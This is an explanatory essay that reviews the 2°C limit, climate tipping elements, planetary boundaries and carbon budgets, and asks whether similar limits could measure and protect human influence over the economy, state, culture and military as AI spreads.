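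Schellnhuber conceded to Otto and Held that a zero-emissions target may now guide action better, but he warned that governments might pick the year for reaching zero rather arbitrarily. They would have to work back from a temperature to justify one year over another. Otto and Held conclude that the two sides have been arguing about different things, since defenders treat 2°C as a statement of acceptable risk and critics judge it as a tool for cutting emissions. The number can be an adequate statement of acceptable risk even if it is a poor tool for cutting emissions. Several vital signs might describe the planet better, but they would be harder to turn into a single limit that leaders could remember and repeat.

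### What made agreement possible, and what human influence lacks

Global average temperature is a single measure that connects the causes of climate change to its effects. It rises roughly in proportion to the total CO2 people have emitted, and many kinds of damage increase as it rises.

No known measure does this for human influence. Labour's share of GDP is the obvious candidate because it is a single number that would probably fall as AI replaced workers. But it measures only the economy, and nobody has shown that human influence over culture and the state moves with it. It could also stay high while most wages went to a few people, or fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

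Climate scientists also had more than a century of thermometer readings, and ice cores extended the record far enough to test Nordhaus's guess. About a decade after his guess, data from the Vostok core in Antarctica supported the claim that temperatures had hardly ever been much more than 2°C above their level around 1800 in the last 100,000 years.

Some economic records are long enough for the German method to be applied to them. If labour's share of GDP in some country had not fallen below 55% in a century, government advisers could allow a further five percentage points, by analogy with WBGU's half-degree, and propose 50% as the limit. They could do this in an afternoon, and the result would be easy to check.

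A limit based on the historical range of human influence would also share the weakness of WBGU's temperature limit. WBGU's range included ice ages, and the historical range of human influence includes slavery, serfdom and dictatorship, so a limit that only kept societies within it would permit conditions that hardly anyone would accept. Scientists could at least learn something about ecosystems and sea levels in a warmer world from the last warm period, but there is no historical example of a society that could do without most people's work. Researchers could therefore tell from the records that a country had left the historical range, but not how dangerous its new conditions were.

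Simplicity is the easiest of these advantages to reproduce. Schellnhuber valued 2°C partly because 2 is a simple number, and because people know that a fever two degrees above normal means a serious infection. A threshold of one half for human influence might have a similar appeal, since people already associate one half with majority rule. "People should still make at least half of the decisions" is as easy to remember as 2°C. But decisions have no standard size, and counting a parking fine and a declaration of war as one each would make the total meaningless. A focal point helps people agree only if they are choosing from the same set of options, as the strangers in Paris were.

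If researchers did find a usable scale, the first plausible figure might be hard to change. The EU repeated 2°C for thirteen years before the Copenhagen Accord, and by then no other limit was as well known. The 1990 warning about 1°C had received far less attention, and WBGU's unexplained half-degree allowance had become part of the accepted number. The best time to debate any such allowance for AI would be before governments start repeating the figure.

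## Climate tipping elements: thresholds in the physical system

The catastrophe view of the 2°C limit holds that some part of the climate passes a tipping point at about that temperature. Researchers have spent nearly two decades looking for parts of the climate where this might happen. They have good evidence that several large ones can shift to a different state and stay there, but their best estimates of the warming required range from 1.5°C to 7.5°C.

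### What makes something a tipping element

In 2008 Timothy Lenton and colleagues defined a tipping point as a threshold where a very small extra push can change what kind of state a system is in or how it develops. Much later work builds on this definition. A tipping element is a part of the climate, at least about 1,000 km across, that human activity this century could push past such a point. Their list included the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and Arctic summer sea ice.

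In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence since then and sharpened the definition. Change must become self-perpetuating beyond some level of warming and have substantial, widespread effects.

Few processes are self-perpetuating in this sense, because most feedbacks enlarge a change and then die out. As an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. If losing one unit of ice causes the loss of another half unit, which causes the loss of another quarter, and so on, the total loss levels off at two units. The loss continues without further warming only if each round is at least as large as the one before.

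Arctic summer sea ice fails this test. Open water absorbs more sunlight than ice does, so melting causes more melting, but this feedback is too weak to sustain itself. The ice has shrunk roughly in proportion to total emissions, and there is probably no threshold beyond which it would keep shrinking after warming stopped. Armstrong McKay and colleagues therefore removed it from the list of tipping elements.

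They kept 16 elements. The table gives their estimates for five, including the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north through the Atlantic.

| Element and change | Best estimate of threshold | Range | Time the change would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet, collapse | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C | 10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet, collapse | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C | 2,000 years |
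| Warm-water coral reefs, die-off | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.0°C | 10 years |
| Amazon rainforest, dieback | 3.5°C | 2.0–6.0°C | 100 years |
| AMOC, collapse | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C | 50 years |

The Amazon estimate leaves out deforestation, which would probably lower it. In 2008, the ranges for West Antarctica and the AMOC were both 3.5–5.5°C. Research since then has lowered the West Antarctic range and widened the AMOC range. By 2022 the world had warmed by about 1.1°C, which is within the lower end of five of the 16 ranges.

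### The simplest model of tipping

One short equation reproduces most of the behaviour that makes tipping elements dangerous:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + m$$

Here $x$ is the state of the system, $m$ is the pressure on it and $t$ is time, all in arbitrary units. The value $x = -1$ represents an intact ice sheet and $x = +1$ a collapsed one. The term $x$ is the feedback, which pushes the system further from zero, and the term $-x^3$ limits how far it goes.

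With no pressure, the system can rest at −1, 0 or +1. The outer two states are stable, so the system returns to them after a small push. Zero is the boundary between them, and the system moves to −1 from any point below it and to +1 from any point above it.

Raising $m$ slowly moves the intact state and the watershed towards each other:

| Pressure $m$ | Intact state | Watershed | Time to recover from a small push |
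|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 0.8 |
| 0.35 | −0.71 | −0.43 | 1.9 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | −0.58 | No limit |

They meet at $m = 2/(3\sqrt{3})$, or about 0.385. Almost all of the rise in pressure up to that point has little effect, but a tiny increase past it eliminates the intact state, and the system moves to the only stable state left, near +1.15.

**Hysteresis.** Lowering $m$ back to 0.38 does not undo the collapse, because the collapsed state is still stable there, and even at zero. The system returns only once $m$ falls below about −0.385, so people would have to remove the original pressure and then apply nearly as much in the opposite direction. Greenland's ice sheet shows the same property. It grows to full size only when the climate is less than about 0.3–0.5°C warmer than pre-industrial levels, but once formed it can survive in a warmer climate.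 If it collapsed at 1.5°C of warming, cooling to 1.4°C would not bring it back.

**Early warning.** The last column of the table suggests a way to detect an approaching threshold without knowing where it is. Near the threshold, the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each monthly or yearly measurement is more like the one before it. Researchers have found these signals in western Greenland and in indirect records of the AMOC, and signs of lost resilience across about three-quarters of the Amazon.

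These signals can miss a tipping point or give a false alarm. At $m = 0.35$ a shock of less than 0.3 can carry the system over the watershed, compared with a shock of 1 at zero pressure, so a run of chance shocks can tip it early. Some systems also tip because the pressure rises faster than they can adjust. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, point out that neither kind of tipping produces the characteristic slowing down, and that in real data it is hard to tell a genuine warning from noise.

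**Brief exceedance.** Just above the threshold, the system moves slowly at first because the forces on it still nearly balance. Suppose $m$ jumps from zero to 0.435, which is 0.05 above the threshold. After 5 units of time, the state has moved from −1 to about −0.52. This is still below the watershed, so the state recovers if $m$ then drops back to zero. After about 8.5 units it has crossed the watershed, and returning $m$ to zero no longer brings it back. If the exceedance is four times as large, the state crosses after about 3.4 units.

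Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in A Changing Climate*, applied this reasoning to simple models of four tipping elements. For a smooth, symmetrical rise and fall in temperature, the theory they used says that a system survives if

$$\chi < \frac{16\,\tau^2}{t_e^2}$$

where $t_e$ is the time spent above the threshold and $\tau$ is how long the system takes to recover from small disturbances. The symbol $\chi$ is the size of the exceedance, divided by the gap between the threshold and the temperature at which warming finally settles. Doubling the time above the threshold cuts the survivable exceedance to a quarter.

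In one model of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the threshold was 4°C of warming. When warming peaked at 5°C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, the flow fell from 9 million cubic metres a second to 2 million and never recovered. When warming peaked at 6°C but settled within 1,150 years, the flow weakened badly but then recovered.

No single temperature path is safest for every tipping element. In the model, a peak of 5°C that fell to 1.5°C within 120 years preserved the ice cap but destroyed the Amazon forest. A longer peak of 3.5°C stayed below the forest's threshold and preserved it, but lasted long enough to melt the ice cap. Slow systems can stay above their thresholds for centuries without tipping, whereas forests and monsoons can do so for only decades or even a few years.

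Ritchie and colleagues assumed the thresholds in their models, so their results show that brief exceedance can be survivable but give little indication of how much the real AMOC would tolerate. Peter Cox, one of the team, told Mongabay (2021) that there is therefore always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change. The resilience researcher Steven Lade worried that people would misread the paper as permission to wait a century. Both are right, because a fast reversal can still prevent tipping, but the finding does not make a fast reversal any easier to achieve.

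### The announcement about coral reefs

The Global Tipping Points Report 2025, led from the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water coral reefs were the first part of the Earth system to reach its tipping point. When the water gets too hot, corals expel the algae that live in them, turn white and often die. Armstrong McKay and colleagues count coral reefs as a regional tipping element because, although each reef bleaches locally, a marine heatwave can bleach reefs along a thousand kilometres of coast at once.

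In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (2025), the report's coral specialists, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, put the threshold for warm-water reefs at 1.2°C of warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C. They estimated warming at the time at about 1.35°C. Asked whether the threshold had been breached, they said yes, but in the same answer they described reefs as "already reaching" a tipping point. They expected the long-term temperature to pass the top of the range within a decade.

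Warming had already passed 1.2°C when the previous report came out in 2023, but that report made no such announcement. McField and colleagues explain that they had since seen a full year above 1.5°C and a global bleaching event that exposed more than 80% of reefs to dangerous heat. They had also become more certain that warming would go well past 1.5°C. Stronger evidence and a worse forecast are sensible reasons for greater alarm, but they don't identify a particular moment when the reefs tipped.

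The wording could be read more strongly than the specialists intended. Science Media Centre Spain headlined its 2025 piece *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return*, but McField and colleagues wrote that they were not saying everything was lost. They still wanted more money for local protection, and thought that reefs could survive at a meaningful scale if warming fell back below 1.2°C as soon as possible. Pep Canadell, director of the Global Carbon Project, set aside what he called the controversy over what is and is not a tipping point, and based his argument on the damage, which grows every year.

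The decline of the reefs is much better established than the claim that they have crossed a threshold. Thousands of reefs differ in how they respond to heat, fishing and pollution, so a range of 1 to 1.5°C for all of them describes many local limits that lie close together. The average of these limits is useful, but few reefs would change abruptly as the global temperature passed it.

### Does the concept help?

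Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that researchers should largely stop organising their work around the term "tipping points". One of them, Michael Oppenheimer, had argued for a precautionary reading of Article 2 because of the ice sheets, so the group's position does not come from complacency about that risk.

One criticism of the term "tipping point" is that it now covers very different processes. Researchers apply it to ocean currents and rainforests, but also to social cohesion, clean energy prices and food waste. Even processes within the climate system differ. Ice-sheet loss, for example, amplifies itself and is irreversible, but is far too slow for anyone living through it to call it abrupt.

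They also consider the thresholds too uncertain to guide policy. A range of 1.4–8°C for the AMOC is almost no help to a government choosing a limit. There may be no single critical temperature, because in some climate models the AMOC collapses in one run and survives in another with identical greenhouse gas concentrations. In that case, more research could only improve estimates of the odds of collapse. Uncertainty about where a threshold lies also weakens cooperation in experiments where groups must act together to avoid crossing it.

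People mistake policy benchmarks for physical thresholds. Interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that this confusion was common among participants in the UN climate talks, and phrases such as "the 1.5°C tipping point" reinforce it. Kopp and colleagues note that the title of the 2022 assessment does too, although its results show risk rising with warming, with no special change at 1.5°C. People who expect a catastrophe at that temperature and see none may stop believing scientists, while those who believe it has happened may give up or support drastic measures such as reflecting sunlight back into space.

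Robert Kopp told Grist that governments often act after a visible disaster, as New York did after Hurricane Sandy, but that nobody will ever announce that "today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing". Nobody would announce a gradual loss of human influence either.

Lenton replied, also in Grist, that the paper misrepresented his field's efforts to define its terms and could leave readers thinking that tipping points don't exist. Abrams and colleagues, including Lenton, Armstrong McKay and Ritchie, gave a fuller answer. They accept that people have stretched the concept and reserve it for changes with three properties: self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and persistence after the pressure eases. Smartphone adoption had strong feedbacks and became hard to reverse, but it lacked a sharp threshold, so it does not qualify.

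They argue that a threshold depends on several conditions at once. The Amazon might survive the loss of half its trees in one climate and collapse after losing a fifth of them in another. They think this makes early action more prudent, since a system may reach a threshold that nobody has mapped.

The stricter definition answers the complaint about unlike processes fairly well, but it excludes much of what people now call tipping points. The answer on uncertainty is good physics but doesn't solve the policy problem, because governments would struggle to write a limit that shifts with rainfall, fire and deforestation. Kopp and colleagues' strongest argument is their warning about benchmarks, which holds even if every tipping element on the list is real.

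In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) want to keep the concept of tipping but worry that it could lose credibility, as catastrophe theory did. Researchers in the 1970s applied that theory, a mathematical account of sudden change, to everything from biology to linguistics, and it lost credibility because few of the applications could be tested. To avoid a repeat, Börner and Dijkstra propose that researchers fit a model in which the system responds in proportion to the pressure, then check whether the system departs from that model and settles into a new pattern because of an identifiable feedback.

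In simulations of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a proportional model roughly explained how the current weakened and recovered under moderate emissions. Under high emissions, the model underestimated the weakening by more than 5 million cubic metres a second, and the gap did not close.

The test works only in retrospect, because the new pattern has to last at least as long as the transition did. By that standard, nobody could have confirmed in 2025 that coral reefs had tipped.

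### What a social tipping threshold would require

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence reinforce one another. That would be a feedback, but a tipping threshold in the strict sense requires much more.

Researchers would need to measure the state, $x$, separately from the pressure on it, $m$. The state might be the share of public decisions that officials could still make without AI, and the pressure might be the cost of an AI system relative to a human worker. With a single index for both, researchers could not tell whether human influence had fallen out of proportion to the pressure.

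They would also have to measure how strong the feedback is, because losses can reinforce one another without leading to a tipping point. Suppose a ministry replaces ten caseworkers with AI, and the loss of experience leads it to replace six more, then three or four more, and so on. It stops after replacing about 25. If the first ten replacements instead led to eleven more, and those to twelve, the ministry could tip, and replacements would continue until hardly any caseworkers were left, even if AI became no cheaper.

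A rapid loss of influence would not by itself show that a threshold had been crossed. AI has been getting cheaper and more capable very quickly, so influence could fall quickly just in proportion to those changes. Börner and Dijkstra's test is useful here because it checks whether the losses are larger than a proportional response to the pressure would produce.

Persistence is harder to establish because that requires cases where the pressure eased. A slow return to human decisions would be weak evidence, since training new caseworkers takes years whether or not the ministry has tipped. Stronger evidence would be a ministry that stayed automated after prices rose to a level at which it would never have automated.

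Even then, the threshold might apply to only one ministry. If thousands of firms and agencies tip at different levels of pressure, their combined loss of influence could look smooth. Climate scientists use the same reasoning to classify methane frozen under the seabed as a feedback without a threshold. *Reconciling global tipping point theories*, which compared mathematical models with experiments on tiny magnets, found that systems able to reorganise in space under stress tend to change in small steps. A society-wide threshold would be more plausible if most institutions relied on the same few AI companies and responded to the same price cuts.

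Unlike ice sheets, people also react to predictions about themselves, and Börner and Dijkstra leave open how their definition applies to systems that adapt. The term "tipping" comes from social science research on white residents leaving American neighbourhoods once enough Black residents had moved in, and later evidence has cast doubt even on that case. Mathematical models can produce a threshold for society, as one of knowledge collapse does, but this shows only that the threshold follows from the model's assumptions.

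While those questions stay open, researchers could still apply the idea behind early-warning signals by recording how long a hospital or tax office takes to resume normal work by hand when its AI systems fail. If recovery takes longer every year, the people there are losing the ability to manage without AI, whether or not the loss would become permanent at some point.

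## Planetary boundaries: separate limits for nine processes

Researchers who can't locate a tipping threshold can still set a limit on the safe side of where it might be. A group of 28 scientists proposed such limits for nine environmental processes, including climate change, ocean acidification and species loss, and put numbers on seven of them in *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009). The co-authors included Schellnhuber, whose thinking lay behind the German 2°C limit, and Lenton, who had helped define tipping points the year before.

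### How to place a boundary

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a process whose disruption could cause unacceptable change across a continent or the planet, and which today's decisions can still affect.
2. Choose a control variable that applies everywhere, tracks the process reliably and has good data.
3. Estimate a zone of uncertainty, the range in which the threshold or dangerous level probably lies.
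4. Put the boundary at the end of the zone that people would reach first.

The group was pragmatic about the second step, so some variables, such as the extinction rate, measure harm itself, while others, such as the flow of phosphorus into the oceans, measure a cause of harm.

The fourth step is a choice about risk. Rockström and colleagues acknowledge that a society willing to take more risk could place its boundaries further into the zone. WBGU had accepted more risk by adding a half-degree allowance to its limit.

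### The climate boundary in numbers

For climate, the group looked at how much CO2 the large ice sheets can withstand. Over the past 65 million years, the planet was largely free of ice until CO2 fell to about 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100. Raising CO2 back into that range might eventually melt the ice sheets, so the group treated 350 to 550 ppm as the zone of uncertainty and set the boundary at the low end, 350 ppm. This may be stricter than necessary to preserve the existing ice sheets, because ice sheets can survive at higher CO2 levels than they need to form, an effect called hysteresis.

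A second argument concerns warming. Each doubling of CO2 eventually causes roughly the same warming, $S$, so the long-run warming at a concentration $C$ is

$$\Delta T = S \log_2\left(\frac{C}{280}\right)$$

where 280 ppm is the pre-industrial level. Climate models put $S$ at about 3°C, counting only feedbacks that act quickly, such as changes in clouds and sea ice. With slow feedbacks, such as shrinking ice sheets, the group used 6°C. The formula then gives:

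| CO2 concentration | Warming, fast feedbacks only | Warming, slow feedbacks included |
|---|---|---|
| 350 ppm (the boundary) | 1.0°C | 1.9°C |
| 426.8 ppm (2025 average) | 1.8°C | 3.6°C |
| 550 ppm (end of the 2009 zone) | 2.9°C | 5.8°C |

At 350 ppm, long-run warming stays just below 2°C even with the slow feedbacks. But the ice record and the 6°C figure both come from a 2008 paper led by James Hansen, who also helped set the boundary, so the two arguments are less independent than they look. The group that set the boundary gave a third argument, that Arctic sea ice and mountain glaciers were already retreating at the 2009 level of 387 ppm.

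The average CO2 concentration in 2025 was 2.8 ppm higher than the year before, according to Enerdata's *WMO reports record greenhouse gas concentrations in 2025* (2026). That average is 38% of the way across the original zone. Scientists have since lowered the zone's upper end. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* gives 450 ppm as the start of high risk, which puts the 2025 average 77% of the way across the revised zone. At 2025's rate of increase, CO2 would reach 450 ppm in about eight years.

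Yet the 2026 assessment already places climate change in the high-risk zone, according to Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026). The reason is a second control variable, radiative forcing, the extra energy trapped per square metre of the Earth's surface. Its boundary is 1 watt, and in 2009 the zone between that boundary and high risk ended at 1.5 watts. Globaia's *A Living Planet* (2026) puts the current value at 3.1 watts. Two reasonable measures of the same process therefore lead to different conclusions.

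CO2 passed 350 ppm in 1987, according to *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* (Thompson, 2026). The group proposed the 350 ppm boundary 22 years later, so it could never give advance warning, but it does show how far CO2 would have to fall.

### Processes with no known global threshold

The climate boundary is set to avoid a physical threshold, the loss of the ice sheets. For farmland, fresh water, nitrogen and biodiversity, the group knew of no planetary threshold. They argued that these processes can still become dangerous in two ways. Many lakes or forests may collapse separately and together become a global problem. Gradual losses can also push another process towards its threshold, as when cleared forests stop absorbing carbon.

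In these cases the zone of uncertainty surrounds a level that the group judged dangerous. For nitrogen, the group proposed a boundary of 35 million tonnes a year taken from the air by industry and farming, about a quarter of what land ecosystems take up naturally. They described its position as highly uncertain.

The planetary boundaries use the Holocene, the fairly stable climate period that began about 11,700 years ago, as their reference point. Farming, cities and complex societies developed during this period, and people built their economies around its rainfall and coastlines. Without human pressure, Holocene conditions might have lasted thousands of years longer. Unlike WBGU's range, this baseline excludes ice ages.

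### From three crossed boundaries to seven

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries* traces the revisions, and the *Planetary Health Check* (2026), an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), gives the latest count.

| Year | Boundaries crossed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3 | Climate, biodiversity and nitrogen |
| 2015 | 4 | Land use added; phosphorus joined nitrogen |
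| 2023 | 6 | Fresh water and synthetic substances added; first numbers for all nine |
| 2025 | 7 | Ocean acidification added |
| 2026 | 7 | No new crossing, but all seven worsened |

The number of crossed boundaries rose by four in 16 years, partly because the measures changed. In 2009 the land boundary was a cap on cropland at 15% of ice-free land, and actual cropland was below it. Later versions measure how much of the original forest remains, which is now 59%, short of the 75% boundary. The freshwater boundary was originally a cap on water use of 4,000 cubic kilometres a year, and actual use was below that too. It now limits the share of land where river flows or soil moisture depart from their pre-industrial range, and the current share is over the limit.

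Even a small revision can change whether a boundary counts as crossed. The 2009 boundary for ocean acidification worked out at 2.75 on a scale of how easily sea creatures can build shells, where lower is worse. By 2025 the boundary was 2.86 and the ocean stood at 2.84, so it had crossed the new boundary but would not have crossed the 2009 one. Scientists also relax boundaries. They raised the nitrogen limit from 35 to 62 million tonnes, although actual use, at 165 million, is far above both.

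Better measures are a good reason to revise a boundary. But after a revision, the number of boundaries crossed reflects changes in the method as well as changes in the planet, so anyone who wants the trend has to look at each variable separately.

Ozone is the one clear success. By 2005 the concentration of ozone-depleting gases in the lower atmosphere had fallen 8–9% from its peak in the early 1990s. This decline was the result of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty governments agreed in 1987, before the planetary boundaries were proposed. The Stockholm Resilience Centre reports that the framework now underlies legally binding EU action plans, and that several countries have assessed their own share of the pressure on the boundaries. However, no treaty obliges governments to stay within the nine limits.

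### Are the boundaries firmer than the evidence?

Legal Planet's *How useful are “planetary boundaries”?* (2009) complained that people would repeat very uncertain numbers without mentioning the uncertainty. Its example was the biodiversity limit, which the group set at ten times the natural extinction rate. The blog called this figure "a complete shot in the dark" that readers would take for a firm limit.

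The group had called its boundaries rough first estimates and printed a tenfold zone of uncertainty for extinctions, which answers the charge of concealment. But the critic was right about how people would use the numbers. Current versions still use the limit of ten, and PIK now describes the boundaries as "scientifically defined guardrails", which leaves out the judgement about risk.

Another objection is that a boundary is arbitrary if there is no threshold behind it. Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 revision, told Scientific American that crossing a boundary is like having high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack without guaranteeing one. This is a good defence of having a limit, since gradual risks need limits too, but it does not justify a particular number. *On the system properties of the planetary boundaries* (2013) also found that researchers were still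 debating which control variables to use.

Global figures can also hide local damage. The world is within its boundary for aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, but Sangomla notes that South Asia is not. The global variable compares the two hemispheres, so it is a poor guide to the air over Delhi. The boundaries for forests and freshwater handle this better. Forests have separate minimums of 85% for tropical and northern forests and 50% for temperate ones, and the freshwater variable adds up local departures instead of averaging them.

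The Holocene baseline also involves a value judgement. It treats the conditions in which farming began as the desirable state, although people have since transformed the land to feed billions. Rockström and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unacceptable change is normative. Their choice of baseline is still easy to defend, because nearly everyone depends on harvests and stable coastlines.

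The hardest objection to answer seems to be that people may read a boundary as permission to use up everything below it. In 2009 a government could have treated the gap between existing cropland and the 15% limit as land available for clearing. This would have been a mistake, because under the group's method each boundary holds only if people have crossed none of the others, and the group estimated that they had already crossed three. The remaining margins were therefore smaller than they appeared from the published numbers, but nobody had calculated by how much.

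### Separate limits for the economy, the state, culture and the military

In 2026 researchers proposed a tenth planetary boundary for the waste heat that AI produces, which is a different question from whether people keep their influence. The framework's method is more relevant to human influence than its subject matter, because it does not require one measure for everything. Governments could set a limit for each part of society, as in this illustration:

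| Domain | Possible control variable | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Share of a typical household's income that comes from work | Ownership of capital |
| State | Share of essential public services that staff could run for a month without AI | Whether laws still reflect what voters want |
| Culture | Share of reading, viewing and listening time spent on works that people made | Human authors repeating what AI told them |
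| Military | Number of weapons that can kill without a person who is able to refuse | Whether anyone ever does refuse |

Separate limits would reveal trade-offs that a single index could hide. For example, if the state replaced lost wages with payments, an index of living standards would hold steady, but a limit on income from work would show that households had come to depend on the state.

Public services can illustrate the four steps. Suppose experts conclude that a government loses the ability to rebuild its services when the share that staff can run without AI falls below a threshold somewhere between 30% and 60%. Because a lower share is worse, the boundary is set at 60%, the safe end of the zone. A government at 50% would have crossed the boundary, although it might well still be able to recover.

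The panel would struggle to justify the range because it would have no equivalent of the climate scientists' record of when ice sheets formed. Past computer failures show how long an office takes to resume work by hand, but not whether a government that dismissed its experienced staff years ago could train replacements.

Precaution does not make up for knowing very little about where a threshold lies. If a panel could say only that culture becomes dangerous once AI makes some share of it between 10% and 90%, the precautionary rule would put the boundary at 10%. Governments would probably ignore a limit that strict with so little evidence behind it.

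The boundary for synthetic substances suggests a way around this. Scientists did not know what quantity would be dangerous, so they limited the share of chemicals that companies release without adequate safety testing to zero. The military limit in the table could work the same way. A rule that no weapon may kill unless a person could have refused to let it does not require an estimate of how many weapons without this safeguard would be too many.

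For AI, the nearest equivalent to the Holocene baseline is the recent past, perhaps 1990 to 2020, when almost every institution still depended on people. The ozone boundary provides a precedent for such a short baseline, since the group compared ozone with its level in 1964–1980. Researchers could use these decades to measure what AI has changed, but they could not assume that everyone wants to preserve them, because billions of people had little say in how their countries were run. A loss of influence among citizens would also serve rulers' interests, unlike failed harvests, which benefit few people.

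A minimum standard that people in any period could recognise might be a better baseline than a set of dates. For example, the standard could be that citizens can remove their government or that soldiers can refuse an order. Many countries would fail such a test before adopting any AI, so researchers would have to record where each country started and track the change from there.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the domains interact. If they do, four independent limits would be too lenient. The 60% minimum for public services might be adequate while most households earn their own living and can strike or withhold taxes. Once most households live on state payments, an unaccountable administration could do more harm, and the safe minimum might be 75%. The panel would need to publish both figures and the condition for switching between them, which the planetary boundaries group did not do in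 2009.

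## Carbon budgets: limiting a total that accumulates

A carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit while keeping warming within a given limit, at a stated probability. Temperature limits and planetary boundaries do not specify this amount. In November 2026 the central estimate of the remaining budget for 1.5°C was 150 billion tonnes, about three and a half years of emissions.

### Why only the total counts

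In 2009 several research groups, including teams led by Myles Allen, Malte Meinshausen and Damon Matthews, linked warming to the total CO2 emitted over time rather than the amount emitted in any particular year. In *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*, Matthews and colleagues (2009) divided warming by total emissions and found that the ratio hardly depended on how much CO2 was already in the air or how fast that amount was rising. They estimated the ratio at 1.0–2.1°C per trillion tonnes of carbon.

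This near-straight line is surprising, because each extra ppm of CO2 in the air causes less warming than the one before. Under the formula used for the climate boundary, with fast feedbacks only, a rise from 350 to 360 ppm eventually causes 0.12°C of warming, while a rise from 550 to 560 ppm causes 0.08°C. Later tonnes would therefore cause less warming if the same share of each tonne stayed in the air.

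But the share of emitted CO2 that stays in the air is likely to rise. Between 2010 and 2019, 46% stayed in the air, the ocean took up 23% and land ecosystems 31%, according to *Global Carbon and other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks* (Canadell, Monteiro and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment. Canadell and colleagues expect the ocean and land to absorb a smaller fraction of emissions as the concentration in the air rises. A later tonne then raises the concentration more, but each unit of increase causes less warming than the one before, and the two effects roughly cancel.

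Two other effects roughly cancel after people stop emitting CO2. The deep ocean takes centuries to warm, so the surface would keep warming if the atmospheric CO2 concentration stayed fixed. But the ocean and land keep absorbing CO2, so the concentration falls. The temperature therefore stays roughly level for decades or longer, and a tonne emitted decades ago contributes about as much to today's warming as a more recent one.

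Jones, Friedlingstein and colleagues (2025), in *TCRE and ZEC Assessment Workshop*, a report on a meeting of specialists, describe this as a fine balance between strong opposing effects. They see increasing evidence that the balance depends on how warm the world already is. In one NASA model, the world cools more after emissions stop if it was warmer to begin with, but other models do not show this. Canadell and colleagues have high confidence that warming will rise in a near-straight line with total CO2 emissions this century, for warming up to at least 2°C. They have low confidence that this relationship will hold after 2100 if people are by then removing more CO2 than they emit.

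The linear relationship between total emissions and warming is reliable enough to set a budget for 1.5 or 2°C. It also removes a difficulty with Article 2, which sets its goal as a concentration. Scientists can estimate peak warming from total emissions more precisely than eventual warming from a concentration.

### The formula

Rogelj, Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets*, wrote the budget as an equation:

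$$B = \frac{T_{\text{limit}} - T_{\text{to date}} - T_{\text{other}} - T_{\text{to come}}}{\text{TCRE}} - E_{\text{feedbacks}}$$

The top line is the warming that CO2 can still cause within the limit. It equals the limit minus the warming that people have already caused, the further warming expected from everything other than CO2 ($T_{\text{other}}$), and any warming still to come after CO2 emissions stop. $T_{\text{other}}$ covers gases such as methane, and also sulphur pollution, which cools the planet, so cleaning up sulphur uses part of the budget.

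TCRE, the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, is the warming per tonne emitted. The IPCC's central value is 1.65°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Each tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so this equals 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. The last term corrects for feedbacks that the main estimate leaves out, chiefly the carbon that thawing permafrost releases.

With the values in the IPCC chapter, the calculation for 1.5°C looks like this:

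| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Limit | 1.50°C |
| Subtract warming to date (2010–2019 average) | −1.07°C |
| Subtract further warming from other gases and pollution | −0.10°C |
| Subtract warming still to come | −0.00°C |
| Warming left for CO2 | 0.33°C |
| Divide by 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes | 733 billion tonnes |
| Subtract CO2 emitted from 2015, the middle of that decade, to the end of 2019 | −210 billion tonnes |
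| Subtract the correction for feedbacks | −11 billion tonnes |
| Budget from January 2020 | 512 billion tonnes |

The IPCC rounds the budget to the nearest 50 billion tonnes, which gives 500 billion. It estimates that other gases and pollution will add 0.1–0.2°C of further warming. If they added 0.2°C instead of 0.1°C, the budget would be only about 290 billion tonnes, so a tenth of a degree changes the budget by roughly 220 billion tonnes.

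By 2026 that was more than the remaining budget. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the latest release from an international group that tracks annual emissions, puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes of CO2 and the year's emissions at 43.3 billion. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, the remaining budget corresponds to 0.07°C and the year's emissions to 0.02°C.

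If emissions are to fall to zero in a straight line, each year of delay in starting also brings the deadline for reaching zero forward by a year. A budget of 150 billion tonnes allows about seven years for emissions to fall from 43.3 billion tonnes a year to zero. If emissions stayed level for a year first, 107 billion tonnes would remain, and the fall to zero would have to take less than five years.

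### Why published budgets differ

| Estimate | Counted from | Left for 1.5°C, in billion tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | January 2020 | 500 |
| Global Carbon Project, 2025 edition | January 2026 | 170 |
| IGCC | January 2026 | 130 |
| Global Carbon Project, 2026 edition | Late 2026 | 150 |

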